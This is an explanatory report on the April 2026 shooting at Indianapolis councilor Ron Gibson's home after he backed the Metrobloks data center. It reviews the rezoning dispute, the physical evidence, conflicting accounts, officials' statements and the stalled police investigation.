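# The police investigation of the April 2026 shooting at Ron Gibson's Indianapolis home

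## The data center dispute before the shooting

Ron Gibson, a Democrat, represents District 8 on the Indianapolis City-County Council, the legislature of Indianapolis and Marion County. In the early hours of 6 April 2026, someone fired about 13 shots at the front door of his home and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Five days earlier, the Metropolitan Development Commission, the appointed city body that rules on rezoning requests before they go to the council, had approved a $500 million data center in his district. Gibson had publicly argued for the project since October 2025.

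Data centers are buildings full of computers that store and process digital information. AI systems need a great deal of computing, and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are racing to add capacity for them, according to Angelo's Fortune article *A councilmember backed a data center project* (2026). Mirror Indy (2026), a nonprofit local newsroom, reports that developers like Indiana for its cheap land and for tax breaks that the state legislature approved in 2019.

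### The Metrobloks plan

Metrobloks, a Los Angeles company, wanted to build a data center in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood on the near northeast side of Indianapolis. It filed its rezoning petition on 16 October 2025, days after residents stopped traffic to protest the project, Mirror Indy reported. Nearly all the coverage from the spring gave a figure of $500 million for the project. By July, the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy development staff recommend $56M in tax breaks for Martindale-Brightwood data center* (2026) put the cost of developing the campus at $250 million.

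The site covers 13.68 acres near 25th Street and Sherman Drive and once held a drive-in theater, which closed in the 1980s. The city's planning agency, the Department of Metropolitan Development (2026), recorded the land's current use as truck and trailer parking, though supporters of the project usually called it vacant. A railroad runs along the south side, and single-family houses stand across Sherman Drive to the west.

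Metrobloks' site plan shows two buildings, one of about 112,640 square feet with 25 generators and one of about 55,500 square feet with 11. The company asked to build up to 70 feet high where the zoning allows 38. The project's design capacity at full buildout is 72 megawatts, according to *$500m Data Center Approved For Construction Outside Indianapolis* (Young, 2026), a post on a site that tracks the industry. Metrobloks said it would buy its electricity under contract from AES Indiana, the local utility. It described a closed-loop cooling system, which recirculates the same water after a first fill of about 19,000 gallons for one building and 47,500 for the other.

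Gibson gave the public radio station WFYI (2025) a memo from the company that listed general computing, AI and machine learning among the planned uses. WIBC's *Metrobloks' $500M Data Center Approved for Indy Neighborhood* reported that the company's attorney, Tyler Ochs, told the commission the tenants could be schools, hospitals, banks and everyday businesses.

### What residents objected to

Martindale-Brightwood grew up around railroads and lead smelting, and residents have spent years trying to clean up the contamination those industries left behind. Indiana Public Media's *Controversial data center is approved for Indianapolis neighborhood* (2026) reports that much of the opposition grew out of this history. People who already lived with lead in the soil did not want another industrial site nearby, and they worried about its noise, water use and power demand. Cierra Johnson, president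 of the group One Voice Martindale Brightwood, also said a data center did not fit the neighborhood's quality-of-life plan, which sets goals for 2025 to 2030.

Residents also expected higher utility bills and objected to tax breaks for a development with few permanent jobs. Protect Martindale Brightwood, the neighborhood group formed to oppose the data center, called it a heavy industrial project. Josh Riddick, an organizer with the Black Church Coalition, said that Indianapolis has no zoning category for data centers, so if one could be built beside a grocery store, a library and houses, one could be built anywhere in the city.

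The city's own file supports some of these worries. The noise study that Metrobloks submitted found that the chillers and generators would exceed the recommended levels of 55 decibels at residential property lines and 65 at commercial ones. The study took those levels from other Indiana towns and federal guidelines because the Indianapolis ordinance sets no numeric limit. It recommended sound barriers, and the planners made barriers a condition of their support. On jobs, the planners accepted a smaller parking lot because a working data center employs few people.

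The objection about water looks weaker if the company's figures hold, since a closed loop needs little water after the first fill. The effect on electricity is harder to judge, because large new loads may still raise other customers' rates even if Metrobloks pays all the project's utility costs, as Ochs promised. Goldman Sachs economists expect data centers to account for about 40% of the growth in US power demand over five years (Sarnoff, 2026, *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home after vote*, ABC News).

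### Why Gibson supported it

At a community forum on 8 January 2026, Gibson said some data centers were bad for the community and some could be a good investment, and that the council had to work out which were which, according to Mirror Indy (2026). He put Metrobloks in the second group. The previous October, he had contrasted it with a 468-acre Google proposal in Franklin Township that the company had withdrawn in September.

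Five days after the forum, Gibson wrote to the commission in "strong support" of the rezoning. Benson (2026) of Mirror Indy reported that Gibson said construction would bring short-term jobs and the finished building would bring longer-term ones in work such as landscaping and maintenance. He also said the facility would not compete with residents for water and that sound barriers would deal with the noise. He attributed his constituents' concerns to confusion between this data center and others. At that point, he was one of two people who had sent letters in favor. Several dozen had written against the rezoning, including State Senator La Keisha Jackson and State Representative Gregory Porter.

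His main argument was that the project would put a long-dormant site to use. In the letter he called this "a rare and significant opportunity," and he repeated the phrase in an email to Mirror Indy when local clergy accused him of disrespecting pastors who disagreed with him. He denied this and said he had told some of them "that we will have to agree to disagree."

Estimates put the data center's property tax at up to $10 million a year, and Metrobloks pledged $2.5 million to the neighborhood. Rauworth (2026) reported in the Indianapolis Recorder article *Metrobloks data center moves forward in Martindale Brightwood after rezoning approval* that Gibson said at least $20 million in further investment could follow. But the company's chief executive, Ernest Popescu, said at the 1 April hearing that the community money could rise to $20 million depending on the size of a tax abatement, which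 the two sides were still negotiating.

Several organizations shared Gibson's support for the data center, though few of his neighbors did. The Indy Chamber and several labor unions wrote in support. So did Indy Economic Development (2026), the city's business-recruitment nonprofit, which cited the expected tax revenue and the company's promise to cover its own infrastructure costs. Mayor Joe Hogsett chairs the nonprofit's board, but his office said the administration stays out of zoning decisions. The Greater Indianapolis NAACP first backed the project but sided with opposing residents in a letter of 9 March, Mirror Indy reported.

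### How the rezoning moved through the city

According to a Mirror Indy (2026) guide for residents, a data center developer in Indianapolis can take one of two routes. If the project needs a different zoning classification, the developer files for a rezoning, which goes to the commission and then the council. If the existing zoning will do, the developer can request variances alone, which are exceptions to particular rules such as a height limit, and the council has no say. Metrobloks needed both, so it asked to move the site from a light industrial district to a special commercial district that would allow a data center, and requested variances on height, setback from the street and parking.

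City planners, who review petitions first, recommended approval subject to six commitments, including the sound barriers and restricting equipment testing to the hours between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m.

The hearing examiner, Judy Weerts Hall, next hears each side for 15 minutes, allows a short rebuttal, and then lets the district's councilor comment. Neighborhood organizations had the hearing postponed twice, from December to January and then to 12 February 2026. Half an hour before it began, six other Democratic councilors (Vop Osili, Rena Allen, Dan Boots, Keith Graves, Carlos Perkins and Leroy Robinson) called on Metrobloks to pause or withdraw its petition until the city had set expectations for data centers. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that Gibson still spoke in favor. Weerts Hall recommended the rezoning to the commission and granted the variances, according to the Metropolitan Development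 Commission's *Hearing Results* (2026).

If nobody appeals, the commission adopts the examiner's recommendation. The opponents appealed, which gave them a second hearing before the full commission, expected on 4 March. That day Gibson, who still supported the project, surprised many people by asking the commissioners to wait until 1 April. He wanted the time to "inform the community more about the benefits of this project", Mirror Indy reported.

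After about two hours of argument on 1 April, the commission approved the project by 6 votes to 2. Members asked questions but did not explain their votes. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that Gibson had again spoken for the proposal and that people in the audience shouted at him after the vote. Porter, who had spoken for the residents, called the decision "a slap in the face". Protect Martindale Brightwood said it was considering legal action.

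### The call-down

That left the council, which normally approves the commission's rezonings as a package. The district's councilor can request a separate hearing and vote, known as a call-down. State law, as published by FindLaw (2024), lets a majority of those voting schedule the hearing. If the council does not schedule one, the rezoning takes effect as if the council had adopted it.

Elsewhere in the county, the councilor for Franklin Township used the call-down against Google's rezoning request, and Google withdrew it after a majority of the council publicly opposed it. In Decatur Township, Sabey Data Centers asked only for variances for its $4 billion project, so the councilor there could not use the call-down. A resident who chairs the local land use committee said the developer had done this on purpose, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indianapolis approves plan to build $4B data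 center in Decatur Township* (2026).

Gibson had the power to call down the Martindale-Brightwood project, but after the 1 April vote he said, "I do not intend to call it down." He argued that the commission's job was to judge projects against land use standards, and that this one had met them. He promised to work on making the company's commitments to residents enforceable.

A call-down was the opponents' only way to get a hearing before the council, and once Gibson ruled it out the project was almost certain to go ahead. A call-down would not have guaranteed them a win, because they would have needed a majority to schedule the hearing and then 15 votes to block the rezoning. Six councilors had signed the February statement and a seventh, Jesse Brown, had joined the protesters outside the mayor's office, fewer than half of the 15 needed to block the rezoning.

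### Gibson had not voted on the project

In the first days after the shooting, several outlets wrongly reported that Gibson had voted on the data center. Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026) placed him among the officials who voted 6-2 on 1 April. The Washington Examiner's *Indianapolis city councilman says house was shot at* (2026) made the same mistake in its headline, with the words "after voting in favor of new data center".

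Gibson could not have cast one of those votes. The Metropolitan Development Commission's *Hearing (April 1, 2026) Meeting Notice* (2026) lists the commission's nine members, five appointed by the mayor and four by the council, and he is not among them. He had not voted on the rezoning as a councilor either, because it had not yet reached the council on 6 April. The council approved it on 4 May. Angelo described Gibson's role correctly on 7 April, and so did the Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home* (2026), which said he supported the commission's decision and quoted his plan for when the petition reached the council.

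The mistake is easy to make because Gibson was the project's most visible defender in city government, but it matters for understanding the case. By 6 April, he had written a letter, spoken for the project at the hearings, and announced that he would not use the call-down. That step was still to come, and he could have changed his mind.

### The agencies on the case

The Indianapolis Metropolitan Police Department (IMPD) is leading the investigation with help from the FBI, an FBI spokesperson told ABC News. Shooting at a house is ordinarily a matter of state law, so local detectives usually run the case. The FBI can lend agents, laboratory work or help with digital records while it considers whether anyone broke a federal law. Police can make an arrest, but the elected Marion County prosecutor decides whether to file state charges and which ones. Federal prosecutors would bring any federal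 charges.

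## The shooting and the evidence found on 6 April

Gibson was at home with his 8-year-old son when someone fired at the house between midnight and 1 a.m. on Monday, 6 April. Almost everything publicly known about the shooting itself comes from him. Police described what they found at the house about eight hours later, and the first reports quote no other witness.

### From the shots to the police statement

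Gibson described the shooting in a written statement, which the Indianapolis television station WRTV published in full. He wrote that someone fired 13 rounds at his front door between about 12:45 and 12:50 a.m. and left a note on the doorstep. He said the gunfire woke him and his son, and that he immediately ran to the boy and told him he was safe.

On Monday night, Gibson told journalists that he had woken to the sound of breaking glass, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*. He did not realize until the morning that gunfire had broken his storm door, the outer glass door in front of the wooden one. None of the reports gives the time he got up and saw the damage, so it is unclear how long he knew about it before police did. Police told WRTV that Gibson reported the attack himself. They said they were called to the house just after 9 a.m.

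Some reports omitted this gap. Angelo wrote in Fortune that Gibson woke just before 1 a.m. to find 13 bullet holes in his home, which would mean that he knew about the shooting all night. That contradicts what Gibson told reporters on Monday evening, and the summary seems to combine two separate moments. The local politics site Indy Politics wrote that IMPD "responded immediately", which can be true only if the response is timed from the call.

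Officers found multiple bullet holes in the front door and a shattered storm door, according to WIBC's *Councilor Ron Gibson’s Indy Home Targeted in Shooting*. An evidence technician came to take photographs and collect evidence. According to Mirror Indy (2026), IMPD said in a statement that day that officers arrived around 9 a.m. and found evidence of gunshots fired at the house, that nobody was hurt, and that the department believed this was an "isolated, targeted incident". The department shared no details about a suspect or a motive, according to Wu's Washington Post report, *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*.

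A Washington Examiner article published at 3:13 p.m. included Gibson's statement and photographs. Gibson attended the council's monthly meeting at 6 p.m. and spoke to reporters there.

### The damage to the door

The bullet holes and broken glass are the best-supported evidence in the case because police reported finding both, so they do not depend on Gibson's word. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* published Gibson's photographs of them. The council's communications office supplied the pictures of the door in the Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says someone fired shots at his home* (2026).

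The Fox News article *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (Dorgan, 2026) included an Indianapolis Star photograph of investigators outside Gibson's house. A second picture, according to its caption, shows crime scene investigators examining the bullet holes in the door.

IMPD has confirmed "multiple" holes but not the number of shots. The figure of 13 shots comes from Gibson's statement, and many outlets repeated it.

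### Whether any bullet entered the house

Many reports said someone fired "into" the home, but the police statement, as the Associated Press relayed it, referred to gunshots fired "at a house". The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member’s home* used "into" twice, once for Gibson's account and once for the report that brought officers to the scene. A caller's report is not evidence of what officers found on arrival, and in ordinary use "into his home" may only mean "at his house".

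Two articles reported that bullets went through the door and into the house. Wu attributed this to Gibson's statement, but the full text at WRTV does not include it. Gibson wrote that the dining room table was "just steps from where those bullets struck", which would also be true if every bullet had stopped in the door. Broadband Breakfast, which reported that bullets entered the dining room, gave no source.

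Even so, some of the bullets probably went through the door. Most bullets will pass through an ordinary wooden house door, particularly with only a pane of glass in front of it. Gibson said on Monday evening that he had "shielded" his son from certain rooms, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*. That would fit with damage indoors, though he may just have wanted to keep the boy away from the front door.

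None of these reports mentions a bullet hole in an inside wall or a bullet that police recovered indoors. It is reasonable to infer that bullets entered the home, but nobody has confirmed it. Whether they did could matter in court, because Indiana's criminal recklessness offense covers firing a gun into an inhabited home.

### The note

The note is a piece of paper in a zip-closed plastic bag, with "NO DATA CENTERS" handwritten on it. The public evidence for the note is more limited than the evidence for the damage. Gibson described the note and supplied the photograph of it. Axios, CBS News and Mirror Indy all cited him as their source for the note, and none quoted police about it. WIBC's account of what officers found mentions the holes and the glass but not the note.

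On 6 April the department did not publicly confirm the note's wording, where it was found or who had handled it. This does not mean that police doubt the note. The technician may well have collected it that morning, and detectives often say little about a written message so that they can later check whether a suspect or tipster knows details that were never public.

The bag suggests some preparation, since whoever left the note probably wrote and sealed it before coming to the house, perhaps to keep the paper dry. Leaving it also meant walking up to the door, which carried a greater risk of being seen by a neighbor or recorded by a camera than firing from a passing car. Gibson's statement mentions the shots before the note, but he doesn't describe seeing anyone in any of these accounts, so the person could have left the bag before or after firing. Gibson wrote that one individual fired the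 shots and left the note, which is the natural reading, though two people could have come together.

### Casings, video and witnesses

Police did not say what the technician collected. The reports from 6 and 7 April do not mention shell casings, recovered bullets, a type of gun, doorbell or security video, a vehicle, or a neighbor who heard the shots.

Casings would be especially useful because the marks on them can link a gun to other shootings. A semi-automatic ejects a casing with each shot, while a revolver keeps its casings in the cylinder. Most revolvers hold five to eight rounds, so 13 shots suggest a semi-automatic unless the shooter reloaded or brought a second gun. A semi-automatic's casings would have fallen near the shooter, or inside a car if the shooter fired from one.

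Surveillance video sometimes reaches the public quickly. When gunfire hit homes and cars in the Fountain Square neighborhood early on 21 July, video was in the news by that afternoon (WIBC, *Bullets Strike Homes & Cars After Airbnb Party in Fountain Square*, 2026). It showed people running from the area and two cars heading the same way. A resident whose home and car were hit estimated she heard about 100 shots. That shooting was far louder than the one at Gibson's home and followed a party, so more people were likely to notice it. The lack of published video in Gibson's case may mean that no camera faced the right way, or that police have a recording and have not released it.

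### Where the accounts differ

Gibson gave his account twice on 6 April, first in writing and then aloud at the council meeting. Three newsrooms reported what he said that evening, and their versions do not fully match. Indy Politics published the longest account of how he discovered the damage.

| Account | What woke Gibson | His son | Shots | The note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement, printed by WRTV | Gunfire | Also woke | 13 | On the doorstep |
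| Evening remarks, in Axios | Breaking glass | Also woke | 13 | On the doorstep |
| Evening remarks, in WIBC | Breaking glass | Also woke | At least 15 | On the doorstep |
| Evening remarks, in Indy Politics | A sound he took for breaking glass | Asleep when the shots came, and unaware of what happened | 13 to 15 | Left behind, no place given |

The two descriptions of the sound fit together. The shots shattered a glass door, so Gibson could have heard both gunfire and breaking glass. When he wrote his statement, he had seen the bullet holes and knew what the noise had been. In the evening, he described what he had thought during the night. According to Nightingale in *Indianapolis city councilor’s home shot up days after backing controversial data center*, the local station FOX59 reported that gunfire woke Gibson but he did not notice the bullet holes until morning, which was why the report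 to police came late.

The accounts of Gibson's son are harder to reconcile. Gibson wrote that the gunfire woke them both, then said in the evening, "My son is unaware of any of the events." Both statements could be true if the 8-year-old woke to a loud noise, heard from his father that he was safe, and never learned that someone had fired a gun. The description "asleep when the shots came" would then refer to the moment before the noise woke him. Only the family could say whether he remembers waking, and it has little bearing on who fired the shots.

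The shot counts cannot all be right, since 13 fits the range of 13 to 15 but not "at least 15". The three newsrooms were covering remarks from the same evening, so part of the difference may come from how each one heard or shortened them. Gibson may also have been unsure. Someone counting holes in a damaged door can miss a shot that hit the frame or went wide, or count one bullet twice if it marked two surfaces. "About 13" is the safest figure until police publish a count of holes, bullets or casings.

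A doormat normally lies on a doorstep, so a note described as "on the doorstep" and one described as "under the mat" can be in the same place. The Indiana Lawyer, Dorgan (citing FOX59) and the Washington Examiner, in its caption to Gibson's photograph, all put the note under the doormat. *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (Weddle, 2026) ran the photograph and described a bag underneath a mat. The Washington Times (2026) wrote only that the bag was by the front door. It is unclear from these reports whether the mat hid the bag completely and whether anyone moved the mat or the bag before Gibson took the picture. Detectives would want to know both, because anyone who touched the bag could have left fingerprints on it or smudged existing ones.

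### What the delay could have cost

About eight and a quarter hours passed between the shots and the call to police. Gibson's explanation is plausible, since someone woken by crashing glass may not think of bullets. The delay made some kinds of evidence harder to get.

Above all, police lost the chance to find the shooter nearby. Officers who arrive within minutes can stop cars, search the surrounding blocks and test a person's hands for gunshot residue, the fine particles released when a gun fires. Most of it comes off the hands within hours through washing and ordinary movement. By 9 a.m. the shooter could have changed clothes, gotten rid of the gun and driven to another state.

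The scene could also have changed. Cars can crush casings on a road or carry them off in their tires, and people walking to the door can cover footprints. Neighbors who half woke at 12:45 a.m. might have gone back to sleep and left for work on Monday morning before officers could interview them.

Much of the other evidence would have lasted overnight. Investigators can use the angles of bullet holes in a door to work out roughly where the shooter stood. A bullet in wood or plaster stays there until someone removes it, and it may carry marks from the barrel that fired it. The plastic bag would have protected the paper inside, so a laboratory could still look for fingerprints and DNA on both, and an examiner could compare the handwriting if police found a possible writer.

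Many home security systems keep recordings for days or weeks, and phone companies keep records of which phones connected to which towers for even longer. Gibson's five-minute window makes these records much quicker to search, because detectives can ask neighbors and companies for that specific period. The window rests on his account alone unless a neighbor's emergency call or the sound on a camera recording confirms it.

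## What Gibson, city officials and opponents said in the first week

Council leaders, the mayor, Metrobloks and Protect Martindale Brightwood all publicly condemned the violence on the day of the shooting, and none announced a new position on the data center. Council President Maggie Lewis was among the first to respond. According to Indy Politics, she released her statement on Monday before Gibson released his that afternoon.

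### Gibson's statement and his remarks that evening

In a written statement, Gibson said the attack had "endangered my child and disrupted the safety of our entire neighborhood", and noted that it came a few hours after Easter Sunday. He accepted that public service brings strong disagreement, but said violence was never the answer, "especially when it puts families at risk".

In the full text, which WRTV published, Gibson mentions data centers only when quoting the note. He did not name Metrobloks, defend the project or blame the people who opposed it. He wrote "This will not deter me", then promised to keep serving residents "with integrity and respect for all voices". Gizmodo's *‘No Data Centers’ Sign Found After Shooting at Indianapolis Politician’s Home* quoted those lines to show that he stood by his decision on the data center. That reads a little too much into them, since he could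 have kept the promise whatever he did about the rezoning.

Gibson was much clearer a few hours later, when he talked to reporters at the council's monthly meeting on Monday evening with other councilors standing around him. Axios reported that he believed he had "made the right decision to support the data center" and that it would help the district move "from blight to opportunity". He had been making this case since January, when he wrote to the commission about a long-dormant site.

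Gibson also thanked Jesus that evening that he was still alive. He said of finding the bullet holes in the morning, "I was shocked. I was scared. I was frightened." "My faith calls me to forgive," he said of whoever had fired the shots, according to Indy Politics. "I would just ask why."

Gibson's written statement had included a prayer that those responsible be held accountable. He could both forgive them and want that, because forgiving someone does not require wanting the police to drop the case. His question is a little odd, since the note seemed to give a motive. He probably meant to ask why anyone would go that far over a zoning dispute, because he also told people at the meeting that it was "obvious that it was a targeted attack".

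WIBC reported that Gibson said it was fine for people to disagree, express themselves and share their ideas, "but it is never okay to threaten someone with violence". The week before, the crowd had booed him when he got up to speak at the commission's hearing on 1 April, according to CBS News, and most of the audience had stood when someone asked who disapproved of the project. In his remarks published on Monday, he did not treat that lawful protest as part of the attack.

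Gibson thanked IMPD, the FBI and "Homeland Security" in his statement, and named all three again in the evening. Indy Politics also reported that the Department of Homeland Security was at the scene. But IMPD mentioned only the FBI when it told reporters who was assisting. Indiana has its own Department of Homeland Security, and Gibson did not specify whether he meant the state or the federal agency.

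### Council leaders and the mayor

Lewis, a Democrat like Gibson, wrote on behalf of "the entire Indianapolis City-County Council", which includes the six councilors who had asked Metrobloks in February to pause or withdraw its petition. She called the shooting "an alarming and unacceptable escalation" and an act of intimidation, and said that no elected official or other resident should have to fear for their safety because of their views on policy. Mirror Indy (2026) quoted her as saying the council was "deeply concerned and heartbroken", but the full texts at WRTV and WIBC have "deeply disturbed and heartbroken".

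She referred to a "reported discharge of gunfire", which was understandably cautious for a statement written within hours of the call to police. She was less cautious about the note, which she called a "threatening message". The words "No Data Centers" were a threat because somebody left them at a door full of bullet holes. People hold up signs with similar wording at zoning hearings without threatening anyone.

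At the meeting, Weddle reported, Lewis told Gibson, "I am so sorry that this happened to you and your beautiful family." Lewis offered prayers and whatever help he needed, and said the council stood with him.

The council's minority Republican caucus said it was "outraged and disturbed". In an emailed statement quoted by The Indiana Lawyer, it said it hoped that IMPD "swiftly brings the perpetrator to justice" and that it was praying for Gibson and his son.

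In an interview with Indy Politics, Minority Leader Brian Mowery called shooting up someone's house over a policy dispute "unacceptable" and "disgusting", and added, "This isn't the Wild West." He told frustrated residents to express their anger by voting.

Residents could not have stopped this project by voting, because Axios expected the rezoning to reach the council in May 2026 and the next regular council election is in November 2027. Opponents who wanted to affect the outcome had to lobby councilors or go to court.

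According to the Indianapolis Recorder, Mayor Joe Hogsett said on X that he was thankful Gibson and his son were safe after "a scary ordeal" and that no family should experience such violence in their own home. Weddle reported that Hogsett also promised to use all available resources to find those responsible. It isn't clear what the promise added in practice, because IMPD's Violent Crimes Task Force already had the case and the FBI was already helping.

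The published parts of the mayor's statement do not mention the data center. His office had already told Benson that it did not comment on zoning matters, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought of the data center.

Axios reported that many other councilors condemned the violence, but quoted only Lewis.

### Security at council meetings

The council asked for extra security at Monday's meeting, a spokesperson told WRTV. Indy Politics reported a visible police presence, and WIBC described the councilors as "on high alert". The data center rezoning was not on the agenda that night, so the precautions were a response to the shooting, not to a contested vote.

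The council's spokesperson, Sara Hindi, told Axios that there would likely be extra security at that week's committee meetings too. No individual councilor had asked for additional security.

Indy Politics expected more precautions as the debate over the data center continued. Officers at a public meeting can protect councilors there and may reassure residents who come to speak, but they would not have prevented this attack, which happened at Gibson's home after midnight.

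### Metrobloks

Metrobloks said in a statement on Monday, which Sarnoff quoted, that it was "shocked and deeply saddened" by the shooting and relieved that no one was physically hurt. The company said "violence, threats, and intimidation have no place in civic discourse". It acknowledged that public projects can generate strong opinions but said debate about them had to stay within the law.

The passages Sarnoff quoted do not mention Metrobloks's critics or its plans for the site. The company had good reason to keep its statement short. It had the commission's approval and needed only the council's, and using the shooting to argue for the data center would have risked offending residents who had opposed the project peacefully for months.

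### Protect Martindale Brightwood

The public saw Protect Martindale Brightwood as having more to answer for, because the note expressed a view close to the group's own. In a Facebook post the same day, the group said that it "strongly condemns" the violence at Gibson's home, in the version Nightingale published, and that violence "has no place in our community or our advocacy".

The group also said that any sign or message left at the house was "not affiliated with our organization" and did not represent it, according to CBS News. It described its work as peaceful and community-led.

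The denial is some evidence that the group was not responsible for the note, because its leaders would know whether they had made or approved it. They could not know what everyone who disliked the project might do, and they did not claim to. IMPD had not accused the group or any other organization, though The Daily Wire reported a call for the Justice Department to investigate activist groups for coordination.

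The wording of the note does not link it to the group either. It mentions neither Metrobloks nor Martindale-Brightwood, and by April people were fighting data centers in several parts of Indianapolis and in many other places. Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, told the Associated Press that data centers had become a target for extremists with anti-technology, anti-government and environmental motives, and that local disputes had made them a symbol for grievances across the political spectrum. Abrams was describing a general pattern, and the Associated Press noted that the details of this case were not yet clear. If she is right, the person who wrote the note may or may not have had a connection to the neighborhood campaign.

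The group maintained its opposition, saying it rested on "legitimate concerns, including community voice, environmental impact, and neighborhood stability". It said it would pursue those concerns through dialogue, civic engagement and "lawful action". The "lawful action" may have included a lawsuit, since the group had said after the commission's vote that it was considering a legal challenge.

The group also said that it would not let violence "define this movement" or draw attention away from the neighborhood's problems. The worry was reasonable, because national outlets were now covering Martindale-Brightwood because of a shooting, and many of their readers would first hear of the residents' objections as background to a crime. A week earlier, coverage of the project had mostly concerned lead in the soil, noise, electricity and tax breaks. The group urged everyone involved to focus on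 "respectful engagement" and on solutions that served the neighborhood, according to Mirror Indy.

### The disagreement over the project

The speakers agreed that nobody should use violence over a zoning decision. Several also wanted the police to catch whoever was responsible, but only Lewis appealed directly for information, urging anyone who knew something to cooperate fully with investigators. Police also asked people, through the Indianapolis Recorder, to contact IMPD or Crime Stoppers of Central Indiana with tips.

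Gibson still supported the data center, which Protect Martindale Brightwood still opposed. Lewis condemned the attack without saying whether the council should approve the rezoning, and Mowery, in his published remarks, criticized the violence without defending the project. This made it easier for councilors on both sides of the zoning dispute to support Gibson personally.

Gibson did not mention the call-down again in the remarks reporters quoted from Monday evening. The Associated Press reported his response to the shooting alongside his statement from the previous week that he did not intend to use the call-down. Weddle pointed out that he still had the power to do so.

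The shooting probably made Gibson less likely to change course. If he had called the project down for a separate council hearing that week, even for unrelated reasons, it could have looked as though the gunfire had worked. This was awkward for residents who had done nothing wrong, because they needed his help to get that hearing and now had to ask for it just after someone had shot at his home in the name of their cause.

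## The search for the shooter and the charges an arrest could bring

Reports from April 2026 said that police had not identified a suspect or arrested anyone, and no outlet appears to have reported an arrest since. If police find the shooter, the easiest charge to prove would be criminal recklessness, the Indiana offense that covers firing a gun into an inhabited home. It carries one to six years in prison. Attempted murder carries 20 to 40 years, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the shooter meant to kill someone, and the known facts leave considerable doubt about that.

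### Who is investigating

IMPD leads the investigation. Mirror Indy reported that the Violent Crimes Task Force in IMPD's North District, which investigates shootings, has the case and that the FBI is assisting. The Daily Wire wrongly left out IMPD, naming the FBI and the Indiana Department of Homeland Security as the investigators.

Gibson and Indy Politics did not specify whether the Department of Homeland Security at the scene was the state or the federal one. The Daily Wire identified it as Indiana's Department of Homeland Security, which mostly handles emergency management, fire safety and building safety. Whichever department it was, its role was probably minor, since IMPD did not list it as a partner.

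If detectives find a suspect, they take their evidence to the Marion County prosecutor. Indiana prosecutors can file felony charges without a grand jury, usually with a detective's sworn statement explaining why police believe the suspect committed the crime. That statement normally becomes public, and here it would probably be the first detailed account of the evidence that did not come from Gibson.

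### Suspects, arrests and charges

The last firmly dated report of no arrests is from The Washington Times on 7 April, the day after the shooting. CBS News also reported that police had not identified a suspect. *Indianapolis city councillor says his home was shot at 13 times*, an undated article on the personal finance site Moneywise, said there had been no arrests "as of Thursday morning". That could mean 9 April, the first Thursday after the shooting, or a later Thursday.

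Police had probably not announced an arrest by the end of May. Late that month, *Proposal would remove councilors’ home addresses from ethics forms after shooting* (Anderson, 2026) and a WRTV report covered a plan to stop listing councilors' home addresses. Both recalled the attack on Gibson's house, but neither mentioned a suspect, and the two newsrooms are unlikely to have both left out an arrest. WRTV had interviewed Gibson, who called the attack political violence and talked about keeping his family safe, but its report included no comment from him on the search.

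As of early December 2026, the press appears to have reported no later update on the search from IMPD, the FBI, the prosecutor or Gibson. No one seems to have announced a special reward. Crime Stoppers of Central Indiana, which took tips in the case, normally pays up to $1,000 for information that leads to a felony arrest.

Detectives may still be actively working on the case, or they may have run out of leads months ago. Police departments seldom announce that they have set an investigation aside. An arrest could also have gone unnoticed if the suspect was a juvenile or a judge sealed the charges. That seems unlikely for a shooting that national outlets covered, but the possibility makes "no reported arrest" a safer description than "no arrest".

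The attack on Gibson's home is easy to confuse with a separate April shooting on the near north side. McDaniel (2026), in *Shooting Victim Among 3 Arrested in Indianapolis Gunfire Investigation*, reported that police announced on 12 June that they had arrested three men on weapons and attempted murder charges over that shooting. That investigation began on 19 April, nearly two weeks after the attack on Gibson's home, when a man with gunshot wounds walked into an emergency room.

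Police could still make an arrest after eight months without one. In August, IMPD detectives charged four men with murder within 24 hours, in four separate cases, the oldest from January 2025, according to WIBC's *Four Arrested in Separate Indy Murders After Key DNA, Ballistics* (2026). But those were killings, which get more detectives and more laboratory time than a shooting that hurt nobody. Clearance rates for nonfatal shootings, the share of cases that police solve, also give little help in judging the odds here, because they usually count shootings in which a bullet wounded someone, and a wounded person can often tell police something about who fired.

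### The motive

Opposition to data centers is the obvious motive. The shooter or a companion left a note about them, and the attack happened five days after the commission's vote, before the council had acted. Sarnoff wrote that the attack appeared to be linked to that vote. IMPD said less on 6 April, calling it an "isolated, targeted incident", which means only that police thought someone had picked out this home.

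A note is evidence of the motive its writer wanted people to believe, which is usually but not always the real one. Someone with a private grudge against Gibson could have used the well-publicized zoning fight as cover. Nothing public suggests this happened, but detectives would normally check by asking Gibson about earlier threats and personal disputes.

Even if the motive is what it seems, it doesn't narrow the search much. The note could have come from a neighbor who had followed the rezoning for months or from someone who had read about it that week. The shooter also wouldn't have needed to know Gibson personally to find his home. WRTV reported that he had lived there for decades, and councilors discussed a plan in May to remove their home addresses from the city's website and ethics forms, so anyone could have looked up his address in April.

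The Daily Wire tried to connect the attack to organized opposition. It reviewed social media posts in which activists urged people to lobby Gibson against the data center. The central Indiana chapter of Indivisible, a progressive activist network, advertised two days of phone calls in which volunteers would use a script to call residents and connect them to Gibson's office. A post on X complained that the project had no support but that Gibson was "committed to delivering on behalf of the developer".

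Jason Isaac, founder of the American Energy Institute, told The Daily Wire that campaigns that name officials and script calls to them raise concerns about "escalation and the potential for intimidation". He wanted the Justice Department to look for coordination among the groups. But the article gives no evidence that the shooter saw the posts, belonged to any of the groups or had spoken to anyone in them. Asking constituents to call their councilor about a rezoning is ordinary lobbying, and residents had few other options once Gibson had said he would not use the call-down. The article also wrongly put the shooting "just days after" Gibson announced his support, when he had been arguing for the project since October.

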